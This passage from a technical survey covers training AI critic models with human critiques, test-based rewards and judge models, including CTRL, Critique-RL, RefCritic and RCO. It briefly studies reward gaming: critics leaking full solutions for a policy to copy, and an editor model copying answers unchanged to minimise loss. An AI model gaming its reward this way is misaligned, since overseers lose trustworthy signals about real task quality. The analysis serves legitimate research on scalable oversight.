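where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ sets how much length is worth. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the shorter one wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

Nobody knows which setting produces the best labels for training a policy. Finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF for each setting, which was too expensive for McAleese and colleagues. They never trained a policy on labels made with CriticGPT's help, and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes label an answer wrongly after reading about a bug that CriticGPT hallucinated.

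### Shepherd: critiques from internet forums

People already criticise one another's answers online for free. For *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected questions, answers and replies from Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit communities, and treated each reply as a critique. They used votes to filter the critiques. For example, they kept a reply that said an answer was wrong only if the reply had a higher score than the answer.

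Forum critiques are varied but rough. For example, one correctly objects that a newer version of Internet Explorer will support a feature, but also asks somebody to kill the browser. The researchers therefore paid experts to write 1,317 more critiques, at a quoted price of $8 each. The experts saw a correct answer beside the one they were criticising, which made errors easier to find.

Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained to imitate about 8,000 critiques from the two sources. In human comparisons it won 49.6% of the time against ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. It made more suggestions that were very useful, but it also misjudged more often whether the answer was correct. Such errors would be a serious weakness in a critic whose verdict decides when to stop revising.

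### HelpSteer3: separate models for feedback and edits

HelpSteer3, which supplied the human critiques used to train judges in the previous section, also includes feedback and edits for training critics. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries produced the feedback and edits (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Annotators for science and coding needed a relevant qualification, such as a degree or experience in software engineering.

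Three to five people wrote feedback on each answer. Each person wrote two to ten sentences, starting with a fixed phrase that rated the answer from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They could look up facts online but couldn't use a language model. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, with their feedback, and dropped cases where even those three differed too much.

Other annotators then edited the answers to follow the feedback and summarised their changes. They didn't receive answers that most people had called perfect, which need no edit, or not helpful at all, which need a complete rewrite. Llama-3.3-70B compared each summary with the feedback, and the researchers removed any feedback that the editor seemed to have ignored.

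Annotators gave feedback on 81,642 answers and edited 14,461 of them. Of the edited answers, 3,274 also had a bad edit, in which the editor followed their own opinion instead of the feedback. Bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits of the same answers lengthened them slightly. The researchers suspect that annotators found it easier to delete text than to write it.

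One model learned to imitate the human feedback, and another, the editor, learned to imitate the human edits. The editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback included clear improvements to make. Human edits keep most of the original text, so the editor could easily get a low loss by copying the whole answer. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model to prefer good edits to bad edits and to unedited answers, then used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which stopped the copying.

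### What the two models add at inference

When the system runs, the policy answers a prompt, the feedback model writes ten critiques of the answer, and a program discards any that describe it as perfect. The editor then revises the answer using up to three of the remaining critiques. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-Nemotron, a strong 70-billion-parameter policy, on the easy prompts of AlpacaEval and the difficult prompts of Arena Hard. Language models grade the answers on both benchmarks.

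| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Policy criticises and edits itself | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Trained feedback model, policy edits | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| Trained editor, no feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Both trained models, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Both trained models, complete | 62.8 | 87.0 |

Feedback seems to help the editor only on the difficult prompts, and the editor did better without it on the easy ones. Even on Arena Hard the evidence is weak, because each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The gain was much clearer for a weaker policy, Llama-3.3-70B, whose Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 74.8.

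With more computation, the two models also beat plain sampling. Using a reward model to pick the best of 16 Nemotron answers scored 88.5 on Arena Hard. Taking eight answers, giving each one 16 useful critiques and picking the best edit scored 91.0 with about as many generated tokens. A newer selection model raised this to 92.7, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues don't report how plain sampling would score with it.

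They also asked people to compare the scaled-up system with the policy alone. On 44 usable prompts, raters preferred the edited answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the comparison supports the benchmark results only weakly.

The feedback model also learned from its annotators to write feedback that often described the answer without saying what to improve. Only about two of the ten critiques were useful to the editor, so the researchers generated more critiques and favoured those with words such as "however", "lack" and "improve". *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) addresses the problem during collection by requiring annotators to write critiques that lead a model to the final caption of a video. The annotators must therefore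 identify each error and explain how to fix it.

### Do critics help human reviewers?

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence since CriticGPT. It describes a code reviewer used at OpenAI that can read a whole repository and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only short answers. OpenAI's programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. This suggests that the comments are useful, but it doesn't show how many of the same problems people would have found on their own.

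The team deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. If $p$ is the chance that a comment is correct, showing it is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0$$

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm takes another 10 minutes. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. A comment that would save only 6 minutes needs a 94% chance. For a model that grades code during training, the team prefers to catch more errors even if that means more false alarms, because missed errors matter more there.

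Controlled experiments are less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), some reviewers started from an automated review and others started without one. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the automated reviews drew attention to different parts of the code and led people to report more minor problems, but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Reviewers also did not become significantly more confident, even when the automated review had identified several serious issues. Following a critic's advice can also make code worse. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) found that up to 24.8% of correct pieces of code received incorrect suggestions.

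Outside programming, the main worry is that people defer to the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied raters who checked facts with an AI assistant, on cases where the AI was unsure. When the assistant showed a wrong verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, raters did worse than without help. In two experiments, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for simple methods of helping people check a model's answers. Showing arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong. But when people researched the answers online, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

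The tasks in these studies differ too much to settle the question. One plausible reading is that critiques help when a person can quickly confirm the reported fault, as with a flaw planted in a summary, and do harm when people have to trust the critique without checking it. *Confirmation bias* also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic data and found that the good results probably came partly from people having knowledge that the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve. A team that gives its raters a critic should therefore compare aided and unaided raters on answers that the critic gets wrong, since an average over all answers can hide the harm.

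### What human critiques and edits are worth

Saunders and colleagues point out that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information. Critiques and edits give a model much more to learn from. The editor in HelpSteer3 could not have learned to follow advice by training on preferences between unrelated answers.

A team can start from public data, such as HelpSteer3 and free forum replies, and pay for critiques only on its own prompts. At Shepherd's price of $8 per critique, three critiques of each HelpSteer3 answer would cost almost $2 million, but few teams need that many. Shepherd's quality rose as the researchers added its 1,317 paid critiques, though GPT-4 judged this on only 52 questions.

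A shortage of skilled annotators is harder to make up for than a shortage of money. Wang, Yu and colleagues give the example of an answer that blames the smell of old age on a chemical called nonenal, and a critique that says it should be nonanal. Published studies support both, so a native speaker with no background in chemistry can't tell whether the critique is right. Giving annotators a correct answer, as in Shepherd, or having them plant the error themselves, as in CriticGPT, removes much of this difficulty. But planted errors differ from the ones models make, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

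People also can't describe errors they don't notice, and a critic that imitates them may learn to miss the same ones. CriticGPT was trained on human judgments but still caught bugs that its contractors missed, because checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. This no longer helps when the report is too hard to check, or when a mistake is spread over many parts of a program, a case that McAleese and colleagues didn't study. For code with good tests, a team can avoid the problem by running the revised program and rewarding the critic if the program passes them.

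## Training a critic by whether its revisions pass a check

A good critique should help the policy improve its answer. A program can often check the revised answer by running code against unit tests or comparing a solution with an answer key. The result becomes the critic's reward, so nobody has to grade the critique itself.

### RL4F: a small critic for GPT-3

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) used this idea to improve answers from GPT-3, which they could query but not retrain. Their critic had 770 million parameters, fewer than 1/200 as many as GPT-3. They first trained it to imitate existing critiques, then trained it with PPO, using the quality of GPT-3's revised answers as the reward.

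For summaries and for plans of everyday activities, the reward was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. For a third task, sorting words alphabetically, a program could compute an exact reward:

$$R = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|\hat{y}|, |y|)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of words to insert, remove or replace to turn the revised list $\hat{y}$ into the sorted list $y$. A list missing one of its four words scores 0.75.

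GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its first try. Advice from the critic trained only by imitation lowered this to 38.9%, probably because a program had generated the errors in its training examples and GPT-3 makes different ones. With advice from the critic after PPO, GPT-3 sorted 66.1% correctly. But it also reached 65.9% when given only the fixed sentence "Improve the answer", so the critic's advice added almost nothing. The critic helped a little more on summaries, where the revised answers scored 52.6 on one version of ROUGE with its advice, 50.9 with the fixed sentence and 55.8 with critiques written by people.

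ROUGE is a much weaker check than unit tests, because a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get a fact wrong.

### CTRL: learning from test results

CTRL, which Xie and colleagues published in February 2025, trains a critic of code. The policy and the untrained critic are the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the policy alone solved 7.88%. One revision based on its own critique raised this to 8.36%. When the model was also given the test results for writing its critique, the pass rate reached 11.76% and no right answer became wrong. Giving the policy the raw test results without a critique raised the pass rate only to 8.97%. The untrained model could explain a failure when given the test results, but it rarely found one from the code alone.

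The first stage of training teaches the critic to write such critiques without the test results. A program runs each answer and turns the outcome into a hint:

- If every test passes, the hint states that the draft is correct and recommends brief, positive feedback.
- If every test fails, it recommends telling the policy to start again.
- If some tests fail, it gives a failing input with the expected and the actual output. For the odd-index function from the first section, these could be `[5, 1, 4, 3]`, `True` and `False`.
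- If the program crashes, it contains the code and the error message.

The researchers tell the model to base its critique on the hint without mentioning it, and they discard critiques that mention it. They then train the critic to write the remaining critiques from the problem and the answer alone.

This stage made the critic better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on right and on wrong answers, rose from 61.2% to 68.6%. The pass rate after one revision was 8.36%, the same as before training.

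### Eight critiques of one answer

The second stage maximises the chance that the revised program passes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y),\; y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, c)}\big[R(y')\big]$$

The critic $Q_\theta$ reads a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ and writes a critique $c$. The fixed policy $\pi$ then writes a revision $y'$. The reward $R$ is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues sample four answers to each problem and eight critiques of each answer, and the policy writes one revision per critique.

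GRPO compares the eight critiques with one another. If the original answer was wrong and only one revision passes, the critique that led to it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. If the original answer was right and only one critique leads the policy to make it wrong, that critique gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The same reward therefore teaches the critic both to fix wrong answers and to leave right ones intact.

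The critic probably learns nothing from most groups, because successful revisions are rare. After the first stage, its advice fixed about 3.8% of wrong answers on CodeContests. If every wrong answer in training had that chance of being fixed, 73% of the groups of eight would contain no successful revision.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but the value network's predictions were unstable. Partway through a critique, the network has to predict whether the policy will write a working program. That depends on the whole critique, since a correct analysis helps little if a bad suggestion follows it. GRPO avoids this prediction by comparing only the final results. PPO did work for RL4F and CriticGPT, though CriticGPT's reward came from a model that scored the critique directly.

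### What the reward changed

Xie and colleagues report fixes and regressions as shares of all problems. With the complete CTRL critic, 4.73% of problems went from wrong to right after one revision and 0.85% went from right to wrong. The first answers were wrong on 92.12% of problems and right on 7.88%, so revision fixed $4.73/92.12 = 5.1\%$ of the wrong answers and kept $1 - 0.85/7.88 = 89\%$ of the right ones. The table gives these two rates for the other critics, also after one revision.

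| Critic | Pass rate | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.5% | 77% |
| Untrained, sees test results | 11.76% | 4.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 5.3% | 74% |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36% | 3.8% | 62% |
| CTRL, complete | 11.76% | 5.1% | 89% |

Almost two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer right answers. GPT-4o's advice fixed slightly more wrong answers than CTRL's but broke many more right ones. The fully trained critic matched the untrained one that could see the test results, so a team that can run the tests when the system is in use may not need to train a critic.

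Macro F1 rose only from 68.6% to 69.1% during reinforcement learning, but the critic's verdicts changed more than this suggests. The labels on the paper's separate F1 scores for passing and failing answers seem to be swapped, because the published combination is impossible with so few passing answers. With the labels corrected, the scores imply that the critic accepted about 37% of right answers after imitation and about 63% after reinforcement learning. The share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, from about 4% to about 10%. Imitation had made the critic too strict, and the revision reward corrected this.

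Although CTRL trained on single revisions, further rounds raised the pass rate to 14.18% after two, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five. With GPT-4o as the critic, five rounds reached 12.48%. If the rates from CTRL's first round had stayed constant, the revision model from earlier in this report would predict 17.8% after three rounds and 22% after five. But the first round fixed 4.73% of problems, the second another 2.54% and the third only 0.85%, presumably because the easiest mistakes were fixed first.

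The critic's verdicts were also useful outside programming. On JudgeBench, it was right 64.3% of the time, about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Where CTRL falls short

The gains were much smaller on easier or newer programming problems. One revision raised the pass rate from 77.83% to 78.84% on MBPP+, the easier set, and from 30.54% to 33.21% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent problems. Four more rounds of revision added almost nothing.

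The CTRL critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger policy that it hadn't trained with. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's score rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one revision and to 25.45% after five. On LiveCodeBench, its score rose from 32.32% to 33.39% with the CTRL critic but to 35.36% with the untrained critic, so training made the critic's advice less useful there.

On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of programs revised on CTRL's advice timed out, compared with 10.54% of first answers and 8.93% of programs revised on GPT-4o's advice. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive solutions. CTRL does encourage bigger changes than self-critique. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the similarity between first and revised programs averaged 0.31 with CTRL and 0.48 with self-critique.

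Xie and colleagues trained only a 32-billion-parameter critic because smaller critics had made policies perform worse in small preliminary tests. With an untrained 7-billion-parameter critic, a policy of the same size solved a third fewer problems, and one twice as large solved 9% fewer. Later work on maths got good results with 3-billion-parameter critics.

### Why revision rewards neglect the verdict

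That later work is by Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*. They trained critics on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using only rewards based on the policy's answers. They tried three versions:

- The reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, as in CTRL.
- The reward is the change in correctness, so a fix earns 1, a regression −1, and anything else 0.
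- A fix earns 1, a right answer that stays right earns 0.2, and a wrong revision earns 0.

With the first two, critics became too cautious. They kept right answers from becoming wrong but fixed few additional errors. With the third, critics pushed for changes, which fixed more wrong answers but risked making right answers wrong. In every case, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

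The difficulty of the problems may explain part of this. The policy already solved about two-thirds of GSM8K, so a critic that approved everything would get about two-thirds of the maximum under the first reward. On CodeContests, such a critic would get 8%. CTRL's critic had also learned from hints which answers were right before reinforcement learning began.

Changing the reward formula makes no difference in GRPO if all the critiques in a group concern the same first answer. The three rewards then produce identical advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the effect of subtracting a constant or multiplying by 0.2. The choice does matter in algorithms that don't rescale rewards, such as the one Critique-RL uses, and when a group mixes different first answers, as in *ReCrit* (2026), which rewards changes in correctness to train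 the model that responds to the feedback.

Critique-RL instead rewards the verdict directly. In stage one, the critic earns 1 if its verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and the policy writes no revisions. In stage two, the reward is

$$R = r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 for a right revision and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 for a right verdict. A KL penalty also keeps the critic close to the stage-one version. (The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, and reports that the results aren't sensitive to it.)

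The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter critic and policy on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the last column, the answer key was used to determine which answers needed revising, so only the critic's advice mattered.

| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy after revision, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | – |
| Supervised training only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 48.4% |
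| CTRL's revision reward | 46.1% | 69.3% | 50.2% |
| Critique-RL, stage one only | 45.9% | 78.7% | – |
| Critique-RL, stage two only | 47.6% | 79.7% | – |
| Critique-RL, complete | 48.6% | 82.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the improvement over having no critic came from supervised training. After that, a critic rewarded only for its verdicts did about as well as one rewarded only for revisions, and combining the two rewards worked better than either alone. The order of the stages had only a small effect, since skipping stage one lowered the score by only one point. Critique-RL also improved the critic's advice, because its lead remained when the critic's verdict no longer counted (last column).

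The comparison is somewhat unfair to CTRL. The original critic learned to judge answers from hints in CTRL's first stage, but Xi and colleagues appear to have started CTRL's critic from their own supervised model, without those hints.

The paper also compared training a critic with training the policy. On MATH, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 45.7% to 49.8%, while training a critic and leaving the policy unchanged raised it to 58.4%. A majority vote over 12 answers from the trained policy reached 56.8%, although it needs far more generated text than one critique and one revision. The benefit of a critic shrinks when the policy is much stronger than the critic. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, the 7-billion-parameter critic raised a 72-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.3%.

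### RefCritic: paying for advice only after a right verdict

RefCritic, from July 2025, combines the two rewards more strictly. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for approving a wrong answer. When it correctly rejects an answer, it also receives the fraction of eight revisions that are correct, so three correct revisions bring its total reward to 1.375.

The methods differ most when a critic rejects a correct answer but the revision keeps it. The table assumes one revision per critique, $\beta_1 = 0.2$ for Critique-RL's second stage, and equal weights for RefCritic's two rewards.

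| First answer | Verdict | Revision | CTRL | Critique-RL | RefCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Incorrect | Right | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Wrong | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Correct | Right | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Right | Incorrect | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Incorrect | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CTRL pays in full for a false alarm that does no damage, while RefCritic pays nothing.

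Sampling eight revisions makes the reward less noisy. Suppose one critique leads to a right answer 30% of the time and another 10% of the time. With one revision each, the better critique gets a higher reward 27% of the time, and the two usually tie. With eight revisions each, it gets a higher reward 76% of the time. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also estimates a critique's quality from several revisions, because a critic can reach the right verdict through a wrong analysis.

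The revision reward takes a lot of computation. With 128 answers per training step and eight critiques of each, the policy has to write 8,192 revisions, or eight per critique. RefCritic therefore trains on verdicts alone for 600 steps and adds the revision reward only for the last 300. The table shows accuracy after one revision for two 14-billion-parameter models, each paired with a critic built from the same model. R1-Qwen is trained to reason at length. AIME25 is a competition with 30 problems, and OlympiadBench is a larger problem set.

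| Critic | Qwen2.5, AIME25 | Qwen2.5, OlympiadBench | R1-Qwen, AIME25 | R1-Qwen, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 45.8% | 49.1% | 77.7% |
| Supervised training only | 15.0% | 46.6% | 51.3% | 78.7% |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5% | 51.4% | 55.1% | 80.4% |
| Then both rewards | 21.2% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 80.3% |

*RefCritic* reports a control in which the Qwen2.5 critic continued training on verdicts alone for the last 300 steps. It reached 19.6% on AIME25 and 53.6% on OlympiadBench, so the revision reward accounted for only 1.6 of the 6.8 points gained on AIME25 and 2.1 of the 9.9 gained on OlympiadBench. For R1-Qwen, the last stage added 1.2 points on AIME25 and nothing on OlympiadBench. For a team with little compute, it makes sense to train on verdicts first and then test whether the revision reward improves results enough to justify the extra compute.

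Verdict accuracy needs a baseline, as the supervised critic's results show. Its verdicts on Qwen2.5's AIME25 answers were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before training. But Qwen2.5 gets only 14.4% of these problems right, so a critic that always wrote "Incorrect" would be right about 86% of the time. RefCritic limits this imbalance in training by keeping at most one right and one wrong answer per problem.

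WebLoop, a method for generating web pages, builds the correction into the reward. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, have the critic predict which of a page's requirements the page meets, and a browser tests them. The verdict reward is

$$D = a_{\text{fail}} + a_{\text{pass}} - 1$$

where $a_{\text{fail}}$ and $a_{\text{pass}}$ are the critic's accuracies on unmet and met requirements. A critic that calls everything broken gets $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. WebLoop uses this reward alone for 15 steps and then adds the average improvement from the revisions, following Critique-RL's order.

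### Critics that solve the problem themselves

A critic could earn the full reward without giving good advice, by solving the problem and putting the solution in the critique for the policy to copy. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, and RefCritic filters its supervised examples for leaked answers, but neither method's reward penalises a leak. One of CTRL's published critiques contains no code but sets out a complete algorithm in five steps. RefCritic's critiques for Qwen2.5 grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning, long enough to contain a full attempt at the problem.

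Copying the critic's solution is harmless if the team only wants right answers. It becomes a problem if the critic is meant to supervise a policy that is better at the task, because the critic may be unable to find a solution itself.

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, measured how much code a coding agent copied from its critic on 50 software tasks. The critic was Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent was a weaker model. When the critic was free to suggest specific code, in 23 of the tasks more than 30% of the lines in the agent's final patch came from the critic. When the critic's prompt allowed only high-level guidance, this happened in one task. The agent solved 32 tasks with the detailed critiques and 22 with the high-level ones, so a reward for passing the tests would have favoured copying. Gandhi and colleagues trained small critics without such a reward. They first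 trained them to imitate high-level critiques from Opus, then used DPO on pairs chosen by a language model.

A revision can also succeed by luck, after a vague or irrelevant critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is right and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. GRPO is less affected by luck than a simple filter is, because every critique of an answer has the same chance of a lucky revision, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels that shared chance. Some noise remains if each critique gets only one revision.

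### Advice during a task

When an agent works through a task in many steps, the critic can't see what later steps will reveal, so it is harder for the critic to supply a solution for the agent to copy. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) pause a fixed agent at a random step and sample 16 critiques of its progress. The agent continues once from each critique to the end of the task, and the critique is rewarded according to whether the agent succeeds. They warn that on short, single-step tasks, the best strategy for such a critic may be to solve the task and tell the agent to copy the solution.

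The Caddie method has no verdict reward. Leaving it out may be safe because the agent has no finished answer for bad advice to spoil, and in use the agent decides when to ask for help. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, a 4-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate of an agent of the same size from 21.6% to 46.9% when the agent had the relevant passages. The much larger Kimi K3, prompted to act as the critic, raised it to 29.1%. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a Caddie critic raised success from 23.8% to 49.7%.

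Training the agent on MuSiQue gave 49.7%, only slightly more than training a critic for the agent. Training a new critic for the improved agent then raised the score to 63.6%, so the two kinds of training can complement each other.

The first MuSiQue critic also helped agents it hadn't trained with, including Kimi K3, whose success rate rose from 38.6% to 51.0%. Transfer to new tasks was less reliable. On DeepDive, which requires web searches, the same critic lowered a 27-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%, though a critic trained on MuSiQue with Wikipedia searches raised the agent's success rate slightly.

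### Who wrote the tests and the answer keys?

Xie and colleagues describe CTRL as training a critic "without human supervision", and Xi and colleagues describe Critique-RL as working without stronger labelling. Both descriptions are fair if they refer to critiques, since nobody wrote or ranked any for these methods, but someone still had to provide the checks that every reward came from.

| Method | Source of the reward | Source of the first critiques |
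|---|---|---|
| RL4F | human-written reference summaries and plans; correctly sorted lists | people, or a program for sorting |
| CTRL | unit tests for 18,820 programming problems | the critic itself, with hints from the tests |
| Critique-RL | answer keys of MATH, GSM8K and AQuA | a small Qwen model, filtered using the answer keys |
| RefCritic | answers to about 120,000 problems from NuminaMath-1.5 | a larger reasoning model, filtered using the answers |
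| Caddie | answers to MuSiQue questions; ALFWorld's task goals | none |

CTRL uses its tests both to write the hints and to reward the revisions. Critique-RL and RefCritic use their answer keys to filter the supervised examples, to score verdicts and to score revisions. An error in a key can therefore train the critic to reject a right answer and then reward it for advice that makes the answer wrong.

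Preparing the checks also takes work. Xie and colleagues started with 26,443 problems and dropped 7,623, including duplicates, problems with malformed tests, and 47 that overlapped with their benchmarks. RefCritic excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions, because a proof has no final answer to compare with a key and a policy can guess a multiple-choice answer. The critic therefore gets no direct training on proofs, although written critiques are well suited to checking them.

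For maths and programming, most of this human work is already done and public, so a team can treat it as free. In a new field, the team has to pay experts to write problems with tests or reliable answers. That may still be cheaper than paying them to write critiques, because a test can be reused. CTRL could use one problem's tests to grade 64 critiques, with four answers per problem, eight critiques per answer and two passes through the data. This saving doesn't extend to essays or personal advice, which have no such tests.

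## Training a critic for tasks with no answer key

No program can check whether a revised essay is better than the first draft, so a critic of writing, research reports or general advice has to be rewarded using a language model's judgment rather than the unit tests and answer keys used for code and maths. People no longer have to write tests, but they still decide what the judging model should look for, and that model's mistakes affect what the critic learns.

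### Constitutional AI: written principles instead of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles for a language model to apply, so that they could train an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" started with a model trained on human feedback to be helpful but not harmless. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, this model recommended an app. The researchers then used prewritten instructions to have it identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite the reply without that content. The model wrote in its critique that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy, and in its revision it advised against hacking. The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then trained a new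 model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model used one of the principles to choose the less harmful answer. That model's probabilities for the options "A" and "B" became the preference label. The remaining steps were the same as in RLHF, with a scalar reward model trained on these labels.

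The method still used a lot of human work. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of its labels. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. The researchers chose the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and suggested that a larger group of people should develop them in future.

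Crowdworkers rated the final model as more harmless than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the raters had instructions to prefer replies that explain an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which has described using both stages to train its model Claude.

The critiques contributed little. The model had not been trained to write helpful ones, and they were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example about stealing from a grocery store, the model wrote that its first revision was perfect, then wrote two rounds later that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children. Small models' revisions were less harmful when they wrote a critique first, but large models did about as well when told to revise without one.

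### RCO: counting the revisions that a judge prefers

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, train the critic with a method called RCO. The critic writes four critiques of a first answer $y_0$, and the policy revises the answer five times from each critique. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, then compares every revision with the first answer. The reward for a critique $c$ is its critique utility:

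$$\text{CU}(c) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y_j, y_0)$$

$M$ is the number of revisions, and $s$ is 1 if the judge prefers revision $y_j$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the first answer. The judge compares each pair in both orders, so the reward averages ten verdicts. If six verdicts favour a revision, two are ties and two favour the first answer, the reward is 0.7.

RCO collects all the critiques and verdicts before training, then adjusts the critic's probabilities towards a target:

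$$\frac{p^*(c)}{p(c)} = \frac{e^{\text{CU}(c)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the original critic's probability of writing the critique, $p^*$ is the target, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\text{CU}/\beta}$ over the four critiques. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the current ratio and the target ratio.

Suppose four critiques of the same answer have utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, the training target makes the first critique 3.4 times as likely as before, the second about half as likely, and the other two each a sixteenth as likely. The second becomes less likely even though most of its revisions were improvements, because the method, like GRPO, compares it with the other critiques.

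This takes a lot of computation. With 8,000 first answers, the policy writes 160,000 revisions and the judge gives 320,000 verdicts for each critic.

GPT-4 graded the trained critics on new prompts, also by comparing revisions with first answers. The table shows GPT-4's average preference for the revision, where 50 means no improvement. The critic is Llama-3-8B except in the last column. Five Llama models wrote and revised the answers. "Trained on critique preferences" means the judge compared critiques directly and the critic learned from the judge's choices through DPO.

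| Task | No critique | Untrained critic | Trained on critique preferences | RCO | Untrained 70B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.2 | 75.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 | 82.6 |
| Summaries | 77.6 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Question answering | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 | 86.3 |
| Maths | 64.5 | 69.8 | 63.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Code | 65.8 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| Average | 72.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 82.2 |

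RCO also raised the average by 8 to 15 points for each of the four other critics the researchers trained. But revising without a critique scored 72.6, about two-thirds of the way from 50 to RCO's 84.3.

Maths answers can also be checked against an answer key. On GSM8K, 42.1% of first answers were right. Accuracy after revision was 58.1% with the untrained 8B critic, 71.0% with the RCO critic and 76.1% with the untrained 70B critic. RCO therefore did help, but GPT-4 had rated the RCO and 70B critics as equal on maths, while accuracy was five points higher with the 70B critic.

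### Do better-looking critiques lead to better revisions?

Three PhD students compared the RCO critic with three other critics on 200 answers. They judged the critiques and, separately, the revisions that Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote from them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they preferred RCO minus the percentage in which they preferred the other critic.

| RCO compared with | Lead for critiques | Lead for revisions |
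|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B critic | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| Critic trained on critique preferences | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| Untrained 70B critic | 50.5 | 19.5 |

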